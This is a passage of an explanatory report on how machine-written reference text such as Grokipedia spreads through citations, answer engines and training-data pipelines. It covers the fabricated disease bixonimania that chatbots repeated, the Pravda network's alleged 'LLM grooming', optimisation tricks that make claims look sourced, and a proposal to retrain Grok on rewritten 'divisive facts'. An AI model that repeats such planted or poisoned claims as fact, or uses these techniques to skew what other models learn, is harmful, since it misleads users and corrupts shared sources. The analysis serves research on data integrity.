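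No published case appears to follow a single Grokipedia error through all five steps. The evidence comes from separate cases that each cover some of the steps.

### The older version on Wikipedia

Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, named the circular form "citogenesis" in a 2011 strip about Wikipedia. In one well-documented example, somebody gave the release year of Casio's F-91W digital watch as 1991 in its Wikipedia article in 2009. The BBC repeated that year in a 2011 article, which gave Wikipedia's editors a reputable source for it. Primary sources confirmed several times that the watch came out in 1989, but the wrong year was hard to remove while the BBC article supported it. The correct year returned for good only after KSNV, an American television station, covered the mistake in 2019 and editors could cite its article.

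The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, lists their guideline's criteria for a reliable source, including editorial oversight and a reputation for accuracy, fact-checking and issuing corrections. The BBC meets those criteria. But the criteria apply to a publisher as a whole and don't establish where it got a particular sentence, so an editor who followed the guideline carefully would have kept the wrong year.

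One person typed the watch error, a journalist reused it, and clearing it up took ten years. Wikipedia's edit history let people establish that the wrong year was in the article before the BBC published it, but Grokipedia keeps no comparable history.

### Grokipedia's citations

Grokipedia makes several of these steps easier. Its launch version took much of its text from Wikipedia, so a reader who checks one encyclopedia against the other will often find that they agree. It almost never cited Wikipedia, and where an entry also has no notice crediting Wikipedia, nothing on the page shows that the agreement may come from copying.

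Some of its citations resemble the county history in the quarry example. The clearest case is the 2017 list of songs that Grok cited for the death of the singer Feist's father. Other citations lead to pages that make the claim but give no basis for it. Tuquero found that several references in the entry on Adele's song "Hello" were Instagram videos offering second-hand information without saying where it came from.

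Grokipedia has also cited Grok. In the launch version, Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 links to conversations with the chatbot that users had shared on X, and another 232 citations of Grok's account there. One such link appears in the opening section of the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. It supports a sentence about the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal, and leads to a conversation in which a user first asks Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's answer ends by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative", but a reader who sees only the footnote number wouldn't know that.

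The contamination scandal did happen, so this is an example of bad sourcing rather than a false claim. Triedman and Mantzarlis use the term "LLM auto-citogenesis" for the pattern in which a user prompts a model to produce text on another site and the same model, or a related one, later uses that text to write an encyclopedia. In October 2025, the two kinds of citation together made up only about one in 35,000 of the total. These citations are also easy to detect because their web addresses identify Grok. If someone pastes a Grok answer into a blog post and Grokipedia cites the post, this kind of count will miss it.

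### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania to show how information on the web reaches language models. It supposedly came from looking at screens and caused sore eyes and pink eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team posted two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers released without peer review. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

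In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions before the disease she had made up.

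She had designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that developers use for training. The April answers probably came from web searches instead. Chatbots available that month used models that had most likely finished pretraining before her first blog post appeared, but a search could find the post within days.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, and that the journal retracted their paper after the hoax came out. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation gave the disease more credibility with the chatbots, because a peer-reviewed article now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, but she describes it as something she noticed and gives no figures from before and after.

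She also suspects that some researchers rely on AI-generated references without reading the papers, according to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*. If the *Cureus* paper's citation came about this way, a chatbot supplied the fake source and the paper then made it look better to other chatbots. Nobody has shown that this happened. Whoever cited the preprints could equally have found them in an ordinary search and not read them.

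The same article reports that some chatbots have since given answers that cast doubt on bixonimania. Their developers may have improved them, but a simpler explanation is that a search for the name now returns news stories about the hoax. In April 2024, the disease's inventors had written every page about it.

One of the newer pages, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), is an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its summary is accurate and labelled as AI-generated, but a later writer could easily cite it as a statement by the OECD, even though the OECD asks people not to do that.

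### A phrase from a bad scan

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. Digitising two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. The intended term was probably "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

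By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. A student checking whether the technique existed would have found it in several journals, most of them peer-reviewed, from different publishers. The publishers responded differently. Springer Nature retracted one paper, and MDPI changed the phrase in another to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper on bacterial cellulose. Its spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2025) that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The phrase had no meaning before then, and Elsevier later issued a correction.

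Language models probably helped to spread it. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The much newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers concluded from what is known of the models' training data that GPT-3 had most likely picked up the phrase from Common Crawl.

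The test shows that a model could have given the phrase to an author, but not that one did. The first two Iranian papers are older than GPT-3. Retraction Watch found that most of the early papers the sleuths identified had authors in Iran, and that the paper Springer Nature retracted matched a Farsi advertisement selling places on its author list. Copying within a network of fraudsters could explain many of the 22 papers, as could translation software that confuses the two Farsi words. Either way, the papers are not 22 separate confirmations, because many of their authors took the phrase from a common source and none can have used a technique that doesn't exist.

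### What answer engines cite

The Guardian tested the answer-engine step in January 2026 by putting questions to GPT-5.2, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. The model cited Grokipedia nine times in answer to "more than a dozen" questions, a figure repeated in 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. The citations came on narrow subjects, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. These subjects included Richard Evans, a British historian who gave expert evidence in the libel case of the Holocaust denier David Irving, and the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump or about several other well-known controversies.

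ChatGPT relied on Grokipedia for information about Evans after he had complained of multiple false statements in his entry there.

OpenAI replied that the model searches a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and that safety filters reduce the risk of showing links associated with severe harm. This doesn't address the problem the Guardian had raised, because a filter for dangerous material isn't meant to block a page that gets a historian's career wrong.

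Other companies' products also used Grokipedia. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reported that the site's content had appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude. The Verge found it in Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, in Microsoft's Copilot and in Perplexity, again mostly for obscure or very specific questions. Trinity College Dublin quoted Taha Yasseri, who compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia, as saying of those findings that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

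The Guardian's dozen or so questions produced nine citations of Grokipedia, a much higher rate than in a larger sample of ChatGPT answers. An early count from the prompt database of the search-marketing company Ahrefs, repeated by Webtree Online, found Grokipedia in about 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9 per cent. If each answer had a 1.9 per cent chance of citing the site, 13 questions would have only about a one in five chance of producing even one citation. The Guardian's questions were therefore far from typical. They help show which subjects lead ChatGPT to cite Grokipedia, but not how often it does so in general.

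### The Ahrefs counts

*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), which Ahrefs published in March, gave the larger count of about 356,000 citations for Grokipedia and 25 million for Wikipedia. It covered several answer engines, and the ratio was 70 to 1 overall but varied widely between them. In the earlier count of ChatGPT alone, Wikipedia had about 2.9 million citations, only 11 times as many as Grokipedia. Most of Wikipedia's citations in the March count came from two Google features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. AI Overviews takes its links largely from ordinary search results, where Grokipedia ranked much lower than Wikipedia.

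Answer engines also cited Grokipedia far more often than its search traffic would suggest. Ahrefs estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as many visits as Grokipedia, but Wikipedia had only 70 times as many AI citations. Relative to search traffic, Grokipedia had about 23 times as many citations as Wikipedia. A site with very few visitors can still reach many people who read a sentence or two of its text in an AI answer and may never open the link.

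Law also reports 0.48 citations per page for Grokipedia and 6.69 for Wikipedia. These averages are less useful because Ahrefs' crawler had found only 737,930 Grokipedia pages when the site had more than 5.6 million. The same citations spread over all of Grokipedia's pages would average about 0.06 per page.

There is less evidence for what happened next. Search specialists reported a sharp fall in Grokipedia's visibility in early February 2026 across Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Stan Ventures, another search-marketing firm, put the site's monthly visits from search at 1.16 million in February and under 210,000 in April. Its traffic later recovered, but dropped again between August and September. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have announced a rule against the site, so the falls could have come from a decision about Grokipedia, a general change to search rankings,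 or both.

The March count therefore reflects only one point in time, and citations may since have fallen along with search traffic. The citations may also have done more harm during the freeze that began in April. DiResta and Robertson warned that answers elsewhere could then pass on outdated information from the entries.

### Why obscure questions are most exposed

An answer engine can use only a few retrieved pages. As a rough model, suppose m pages are equally suitable for a question and the engine picks k of them at random. Each page's chance of being picked is then k/m, or 1 if m is k or less. If k is 5, a page has a 0.25 per cent chance when it is one of 2,000 suitable pages on a famous controversy, and an 83 per cent chance when it is one of six on an Iranian company's ownership.

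Real search engines rank pages instead of drawing them at random, which usually increases the difference. Newspapers, government sites and Wikipedia compete for the top places on a famous subject, and far more sites link to them than to Grokipedia. But they may have published nothing on an obscure subject. Grokipedia's long entries also mention many small details, so they're more likely to contain the words of an unusual question.

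A lack of other pages also removes the main protection against error. If four of five retrieved pages give 1989 as a date and one gives 1991, the disagreement is some reason to doubt 1991, but a model has nothing to compare 1991 with if it comes from the only page about the subject. Claims about obscure subjects are also harder to check afterwards, as LLMpedia's audit found.

Researchers call such a gap a data void, meaning a search term with little reliable material about it. The name "bixonimania" was a complete data void when Osmanovic Thunström invented it. Grokipedia's millions of entries fill many smaller gaps, whether or not anyone intended them to.

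### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network has prompted a dispute over whether propagandists can exploit these gaps on purpose. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, and few people visit them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the sites might really be aimed at the crawlers that collect text for language models. It called this tactic "LLM grooming".

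NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots the following month. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each as a neutral user, as someone who already believed it, and as someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 33 per cent repeated the false claims, and 56 linked directly to articles on the network's sites.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues responded in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their own test of four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often to cast doubt on them. The references appeared mostly in answers to questions on which better outlets had published little. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots were running into data voids and that there was little sign of successful grooming.

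Much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard started from claims it knew the network had promoted, and a third of its prompts imitated a propagandist, so its figure measures how chatbots respond under pressure. The lower figure comes from a smaller set of chatbots and prompts. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter the network's claims.

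The two sides differ most over what the network has achieved. If grooming worked, Pravda articles should also change answers on subjects that reputable outlets cover heavily, and there is little evidence of that. The data-void explanation also fits the Grokipedia results, since ChatGPT cited that site on Iranian telecoms but not on Trump. Data voids are still a risk, because a publisher that produces millions of articles in many languages will be the first to fill many gaps, and can create new ones by inventing events that no newspaper has had reason to report on. Under this explanation, a different remedy would be for reliable outlets to publish on neglected subjects, or for chatbots to show a warning when they find only weak sources.

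Commercial publishers have similar incentives. Generative engine optimisation is the practice of rewriting web pages so that answer engines will select and cite them. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator can make a claim look sourced by publishing it on one website and citing that page from another. A simple check of the citation would pass, because the link works and the cited page contains the claim.

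They trained a program to detect optimised pages and ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9 per cent of them, and 16.4 per cent of those last modified in 2026. The true shares may be much lower. In tests, the program's false-alarm rate differed by 10.8 percentage points between human-written and AI-written pages, so it wrongly flagged more than a tenth of one group. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary pages on the live web and caught 95 per cent of optimised ones, only about 4 per cent of the pages would be optimised, and more than half of those it flagged would be ordinary. The higher share for 2026 could partly reflect an increase in AI-written text.

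Chu and colleagues also rated the sources that the flagged pages cited. They gave 69 per cent of the citations a low score, meaning that the source had little editorial accountability or would be hard for readers to inspect. The share was 74 per cent for pages returned by Gemini and 46 per cent for those from Google Search. The researchers audited only flagged pages, so the figures don't show whether optimised pages have worse sources than other pages.

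### Wikipedia's ban on citing Grokipedia

Wikipedia's editors deprecated Grokipedia in late 2025, meaning they decided against its use as a reference. The Chenab Times' *Wikipedia Declares ‘Grokipedia’ an Unreliable Source* gives their reasons as the general unreliability of text from language models, the risk of circular sourcing and possible copyright problems.

The second reason would apply even if Grok made no mistakes. Much of Grokipedia began as Wikipedia text, so a Wikipedia article that cited it could be citing an older copy of itself, even if the Grokipedia entry doesn't credit Wikipedia. Separately, an editor who pasted a Grokipedia paragraph into Wikipedia could be granting rights that Wikipedia doesn't have, because xAI's licence for most entries limits commercial use and Wikipedia's doesn't.

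The decision blocks the most direct route, in which an editor cites Grokipedia and other editors can spot the web address. It does much less to block the route in the quarry example, in which a reporter takes a fact from ChatGPT, which took it from Grokipedia, and publishes it in a newspaper. Wikipedia's rules would normally accept that newspaper as a source.

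## How generated reference text enters training sets

Wikipedia's editors could reject Grokipedia specifically, but developers who assemble training data rarely consider websites one by one. They start with hundreds of billions of pages, so they use programs to filter them. These programs keep or discard a machine-written encyclopedia entry based on general rules about length, repetition, similarity and style.

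Most leading companies keep their rules secret, but some research groups publish theirs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, describes how the institute built Dolma 3, the data set for its Olmo 3 language models. The web crawl used for Dolma 3 ended on 31 December 2024, ten months before Grokipedia opened, so the crawl contains no Grokipedia entries. Readers can still use the published rules to work out what would happen to an entry in a newer crawl.

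| Stage of Dolma 3 | Web pages left | Would a Grokipedia entry survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text from the crawl | 252.6 billion | Yes, if the crawler found it |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion | Almost certainly |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | Yes |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | A long rewrite would, but a close copy of Wikipedia might not |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Yes, perhaps without its copied paragraphs |
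| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | Probably, and perhaps several times over |

The last column is a prediction from the rules. Nobody appears to have run Grokipedia through this pipeline.

### From web page to plain text

Dolma 3's web pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive whose crawler finds pages by following links. When Law compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia for Ahrefs, about 8,000 other websites linked to Grokipedia and about two million to Wikipedia. But the average Grokipedia entry links to 83 others, so a crawler that reaches one entry can find many more. Common Crawl has a public index of the addresses it has stored, but nobody seems to have published a count of the Grokipedia pages in it.

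A program then extracts the main text from each page and throws away menus, adverts and computer code. Grokipedia's pages have a simple, regular layout, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis, so the program should extract their text cleanly.

The record of where the text came from survives less well. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* notes that Wikipedia is in nearly every open training collection, but that most developers' extraction methods lose the author of the latest revision, its date and the article's licence. Wikimedia Enterprise is promoting its own, more complete version of the data, but the complaint is fair. A Grokipedia entry could lose its "fact-checked by Grok" label and any notice crediting Wikipedia in the same way. Data sets often store a page's web address with its text, so a developer could still look for Grokipedia entries,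 but a model normally trains on the text alone.

The rule-based filters remove spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that are very short, very long, full of symbols or highly repetitive. They cut Dolma 3's collection by 84.6 per cent. An encyclopedia entry in complete English sentences should pass nearly all of them. Bill Adair's entry, which explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, would break a rule against repetition only if the explanations used much the same words.

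These rules check the form of a page, so they can remove good text and keep bad text, such as a false claim in a well-formed paragraph. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested what happens when people deliberately feed junk to crawlers. In one standard pipeline, simple rules removed all the output of a gibberish generator, most of which the pipeline's more sophisticated quality filter would have kept. Similar rules in other pipelines also removed much genuine technical documentation because of its format.

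### Copies of Wikipedia

Removing duplicates should, in principle, stop Grokipedia's borrowed text from counting twice. Dolma 3's developers first deleted exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the remaining pages. They then looked for near-copies with MinHash, a fast way of estimating how much two pages overlap. If A and B are the sets of short word sequences in two pages, their overlap is:

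J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top of the fraction counts the sequences that both pages contain, and the bottom counts those in at least one. Suppose Grok keeps every word of a Wikipedia article and adds the same amount of new text. B then contains all of A and is about twice as large, so J is about 0.5. If the new entry is k times as long as the article, J is roughly 1/k. For its collection of academic papers, the institute aimed to catch pairs with an overlap of at least 75 per cent. At that threshold, an entry that copied a whole Wikipedia article would count as a new document once it was more than a third longer than the article.

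Many of Grokipedia's rewritten entries are far longer than that, so they would pass easily, but some entries that credit Wikipedia would count as near-copies.

When the program finds a group of near-copies, it keeps the one with the latest crawl date. That makes sense for successive versions of the same page, but with a Wikipedia article and its Grokipedia copy, it keeps whichever page the crawler visited last. The program also searched for near-copies separately in each of 32 portions of the collection, so near-copies in different portions could both survive.

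A final step removes repeated copies of passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, while keeping at least one. If this step removed the copied paragraphs from a Grokipedia entry, the text left for training would be mainly what Grok had added, but it could remove them from the Wikipedia page instead. Olmo 3's developers also added a separate copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, which protects the original text in their case.

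Pipelines differ in how they treat copied text. *Dolma* (2024) describes the first version of its data set, which removed only exact duplicates of addresses, pages and paragraphs, so a copied paragraph with one word changed could remain. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another openly documented model, describes a system that uses duplication as a sign of quality. It gives web documents with two to five copies a weight of 3, rising to 10 for those with more than a thousand. A false claim that several sites copied word for word could therefore count for more in training.

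### What quality filters reward

A quality filter is usually a small model trained to tell examples of good pages from ordinary ones, so the choice of good examples strongly affects which pages it keeps. Google's GLaM (2021) and PaLM (2022) used filters that took Wikipedia, books and selected websites as examples of good text, according to the survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023).

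Several newer quality filters are trained with chatbot-written text among their examples of good writing. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the filter for DCLM, an influential open data set from 2024, was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and from instructions and answers written by a model. Olmo 3's filter added two collections of chatbot conversations to those good examples. One of the filters in *GneissWeb* (2025) used 200,000 good examples, of which 190,000 were machine-written documents.

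Olmo 3's filter is a fastText classifier, a very simple program that can process billions of pages cheaply. It turns each word or short phrase into a vector, averages the vectors for the whole page, and calculates:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · v + b))

Here v is the page's average vector, and training adjusts the numbers in a and b so that good examples score near 1 and ordinary pages near 0. The score depends on vocabulary and phrasing, and no step compares the page with a source. A chatbot-written encyclopedia entry resembles the text that both the older and the newer filters select for.

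Another common filter scores pages for educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and a 1.3-trillion-token subset, FineWeb-Edu, selected with such a filter. A large language model first rated sample pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to imitate its ratings. Pages normally need a score of at least 3 to be kept.

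Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could change these scores. They had a language model restructure 100,000 pages from FineWeb like Wikipedia articles while preserving their information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar filters showed larger rises. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. About 6 per cent of the pages scored 2 or less before rewriting but passed the FineWeb-Edu filter afterwards, though the paper's abstract gives about 7 per cent.

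Rewriting a cluttered shop page into clear paragraphs can make it easier for a model to learn from, so some of the higher scores may have been deserved. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't compare the Wikipedia style with other styles, so their experiment can't separate its effect from that of tidier writing. Students rated 100 pages using the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. But the researchers had chosen pages with unusually large differences between the two versions, so the gap across ordinary pages may be smaller.

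These educational filters can process only 512 tokens at a time, or about 400 words. A long page's score therefore depends on its opening, unless a developer splits the page up. A Grokipedia entry of several thousand words would get into the training set based on its introduction, which is the part that most resembles Wikipedia.

The evidence suggests, though only indirectly, that these filters favour machine-written encyclopedia text. A direct test would take few resources, because the launch version of Grokipedia and several of the filters are available for download.

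### How much of the crawl is machine-written

Grokipedia is a tiny part of the machine-written text that crawlers now collect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, that about 24 per cent of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate allows for detection errors, partly by measuring how often the detection programs flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any such text.

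The machine-written share of the web rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The marketing firm Graphite found that the machine-written share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. These findings can both be true because Graphite measured only new articles. If half of all new pages are machine-written every year, the share among new pages is constant, but the share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages join the old ones.

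The 24 per cent includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited, so the share of pages written entirely by models must be lower. The combined share was 27.5 per cent among the least connected sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and 11.6 per cent among the few hundred most central sites, which include Wikimedia's and the Internet Archive's.

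A training set can have a very different share from the crawl, depending on what the filters remove. If p is the machine-written share of the crawl and the filters keep a machine-written page r times as often as any other, the share after filtering is:

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If 24 per cent of crawled pages are machine-written and a filter keeps them at twice the rate of human-written pages, their share rises to 39 per cent after filtering. If the filter keeps them at half the rate, their share falls to 14 per cent. Many machine-written pages are probably thin advertising that a filter would reject, while others have the clear, explanatory style that filters favour. Visokay and colleagues measured only the crawl, so the relative rate cannot be estimated from their study.

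### Grokipedia's share of a training run

After filtering, developers decide how often to repeat each source. If a source has t tokens and the training run goes over each of them w times on average, its effective share is:

share = w·t / Σ(w·t)

The sum runs over all the sources. In Olmo 3, w varied with quality. The developers drew a curve for each subject and used it to discard the lowest-scoring web pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

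The separate copy of Wikipedia in Olmo 3 had a much lower weight. Together with Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, it had 3.69 billion tokens, of which 2.51 billion went into a mix of 5.93 trillion. That makes w about 0.68, compared with about 3 for GPT-3. The two sources made up 0.04 per cent of the mix, although any Wikipedia pages in the web crawl would add to that share. In K2-V2, Wikipedia sources made up about 1.8 per cent of the mix, more than 40 times the share in Olmo 3.

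Some developers give encyclopedias a larger share of the data in mid-training, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, Wikipedia made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining mix but between 0.9 and 1.9 per cent of most of the candidate mixes for mid-training.

Calculating a share for Grokipedia requires its size in tokens, but Triedman and Mantzarlis don't give a total for the 883,858 entries they released. Law found an average of 3,942 words across 100,000 entries, which implies a total of about 3.5 billion words, or 4.5 billion tokens at a typical 1.3 tokens per word. This is rough, because Law sampled entries some months after the launch and the word counts may include reference lists. On this estimate, Grokipedia was already larger at launch than the 3.69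 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in Dolma 3. At the same average length, the 5.9 million entries of August 2026 would have about 30 billion tokens.

The table shows the share that each version would have if a developer added it to Olmo 3's mix and left everything else unchanged.

| Treatment | w | Launch version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Olmo 3 treated Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.05% | 0.34% |
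| One pass over every entry | 1 | 0.08% | 0.50% |
| As GPT-3 treated Wikipedia | 3 | 0.23% | 1.5% |
| As Olmo 3 treated its highest-scoring web pages | 7 | 0.53% | 3.4% |

Treating Grokipedia like Wikipedia would therefore give it between 0.05 per cent and a few per cent of the training run, depending on which developer's treatment of Wikipedia is followed. A passage that appears in both encyclopedias would get twice the weight. Where Grok had changed a passage, the old and new versions would get equal weight, even if one was wrong.

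A source that makes up a small share of a training run can still supply a large share of the text about one subject. A village councillor might have a Wikipedia article of 500 tokens, another 2,000 tokens in local newspapers and a Grokipedia entry of 5,000. If the model trains on everything once, Grokipedia supplies two-thirds of the training text about the councillor. If a quality filter leads to seven passes over the Grokipedia entry and one over everything else, that share rises to 93 per cent. A famous politician may have millions of tokens in other sources, so the same treatment would make little difference.

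### Small-language Wikipedias

In a language with few written sources online, most subjects are in the same position as the councillor. Wikipedia may be the largest collection of text in the language, and people who don't speak it can use machine translation to add hundreds of articles.

Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, and that many had pasted in the output of translation programs. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the edition, eventually asked Wikipedia's language committee to close it, and the committee agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Judah's check of the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, suggested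 that more than two-thirds of its longer pages contained some machine-translated text.

The share formula shows why this matters more than it would in English. Suppose Wikipedia provides 60 per cent of the available text in a language, and half of that is uncorrected machine translation. The translations are then 30 per cent of the available text. If a developer includes Wikipedia three times because it is usually reliable, Wikipedia's share of the training text rises to 82 per cent and the translations' share to 41 per cent.

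The loop is also unusually short, because no newspaper or answer engine has to repeat the errors. Developers train a translation program on the faulty articles, a volunteer uses it to produce more of them, and developers train the next program on those. The errors can affect grammar and vocabulary as well as facts, so a model may learn words and constructions that no speaker uses. Editors of the English Wikipedia would notice such sentences quickly, but a small edition may have no active editor who speaks the language well.

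Visokay and colleagues found less AI-generated text on non-English pages than on English ones. But their figures combine many languages, and a language with very little text can have a serious problem even if it adds almost nothing to the total.

### Machine-written reference text by design

Some machine-written text enters training sets because nobody keeps it out, but developers also produce such text on purpose. Cosmopedia, for example, is an open collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles that Mixtral, a French company's language model, generated to train other models. Unlike an encyclopedia, it has hardly any human readers.

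The same method can fill gaps in other languages. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used language models to write Portuguese articles, tutorials and legal summaries on subjects with little good web text. The starting material came from 15 existing data sets, including Wikipedia and a version of Cosmopedia. Because Cosmopedia is itself machine-written, some of the new text is based on other machine-written text.

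Olmo 3's developers deliberately kept synthetic data out of the main pretraining mix, apart from whatever the crawl contained. In the 100-billion-token mid-training stage, sources they label synthetic made up about 58 per cent of the data, mostly mathematics, code, and questions and answers. These sources included 3 billion tokens of reading exercises that a model had produced from Wikipedia passages, more than the 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the main mix. The developers first tested candidate sources by training briefly on equal amounts of the new data and ordinary web text. Of five kinds of synthetic text from one outside collection, they kept only the questions and answers. The other four, which included summaries and lists of extracted knowledge, did worse than natural text.

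*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such mixtures. It covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the synthetic data was web text that another model had rephrased, either in a clear style like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. The rest was textbook chapters that the model wrote from keywords or outlines taken from web pages. Kang and colleagues mixed each kind with ordinary web text and measured each trained model's loss on text it had not trained on. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

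| Synthetic share of training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| 100% rephrased | No clear gain, and worse for larger models |
| 67% rephrased | Better |
| 33% rephrased | Better, reaching the same loss five to ten times faster in long runs |
| 100% textbooks | Much worse |
| 67% textbooks | Worse |
| 33% textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens, though the gain appears to shrink for larger models |

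The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 per cent. A more capable model did not necessarily write better training data than one with about 8 billion weights.

The two kinds of synthetic text roughly match the two ways of making an encyclopedia. Rephrased web text starts from an existing document, as Grok did with Wikipedia. The textbooks, like LLMpedia's articles, depend much more on information stored in the model that writes them. Kang and colleagues did not test encyclopedias, but their results suggest that training in bulk on a collection like LLMpedia would be riskier than training on one rewritten from existing articles.

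A developer with well-filtered pages might gain less from rephrasing, because the ordinary web text in these experiments was unfiltered and had a lot of clutter to remove. Some of the results for long runs and large models are extrapolated from smaller ones. The loss also doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a model can predict text well while stating false facts. Grokipedia's likely share of a training run is far below 30 per cent, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of adding one encyclopedia. They are more relevant to a web on which a quarter of pages already contain some machine-written text.

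### Musk's plan to retrain Grok

In a post dated 21 June 2025, Musk proposed having Grok rewrite human knowledge and then retraining Grok on the result, which went further than any of these mixtures. He said Grok 3.5, which he was thinking of calling Grok 4, would do the rewriting. VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* reproduces the post.

He also asked users of X to send him "divisive facts" for training Grok, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*. He defined these as statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The request shows that he wanted to change what the training data claimed, whereas Kang and colleagues rephrased web text to make it clearer. If xAI rewrote everything and trained only on the result, the closest match in their experiments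 would be the models trained entirely on rephrased text, which did no better than those trained on ordinary web pages.

Grokipedia looks like a partial version of the plan, but xAI does not appear to have disclosed whether it has trained any version of Grok on Grokipedia. The company would not need anyone else's permission to use the entries Grok wrote.

No developer appears to have named Grokipedia as a training source, but most publish no list of sources, so this is weak evidence that they haven't used it. Anyone using unfiltered web crawls from after October 2025 may have collected some entries unintentionally. Some models have probably trained on Grokipedia text by now, but nobody has published proof for a particular model.

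### An encyclopedia made to pollute training data

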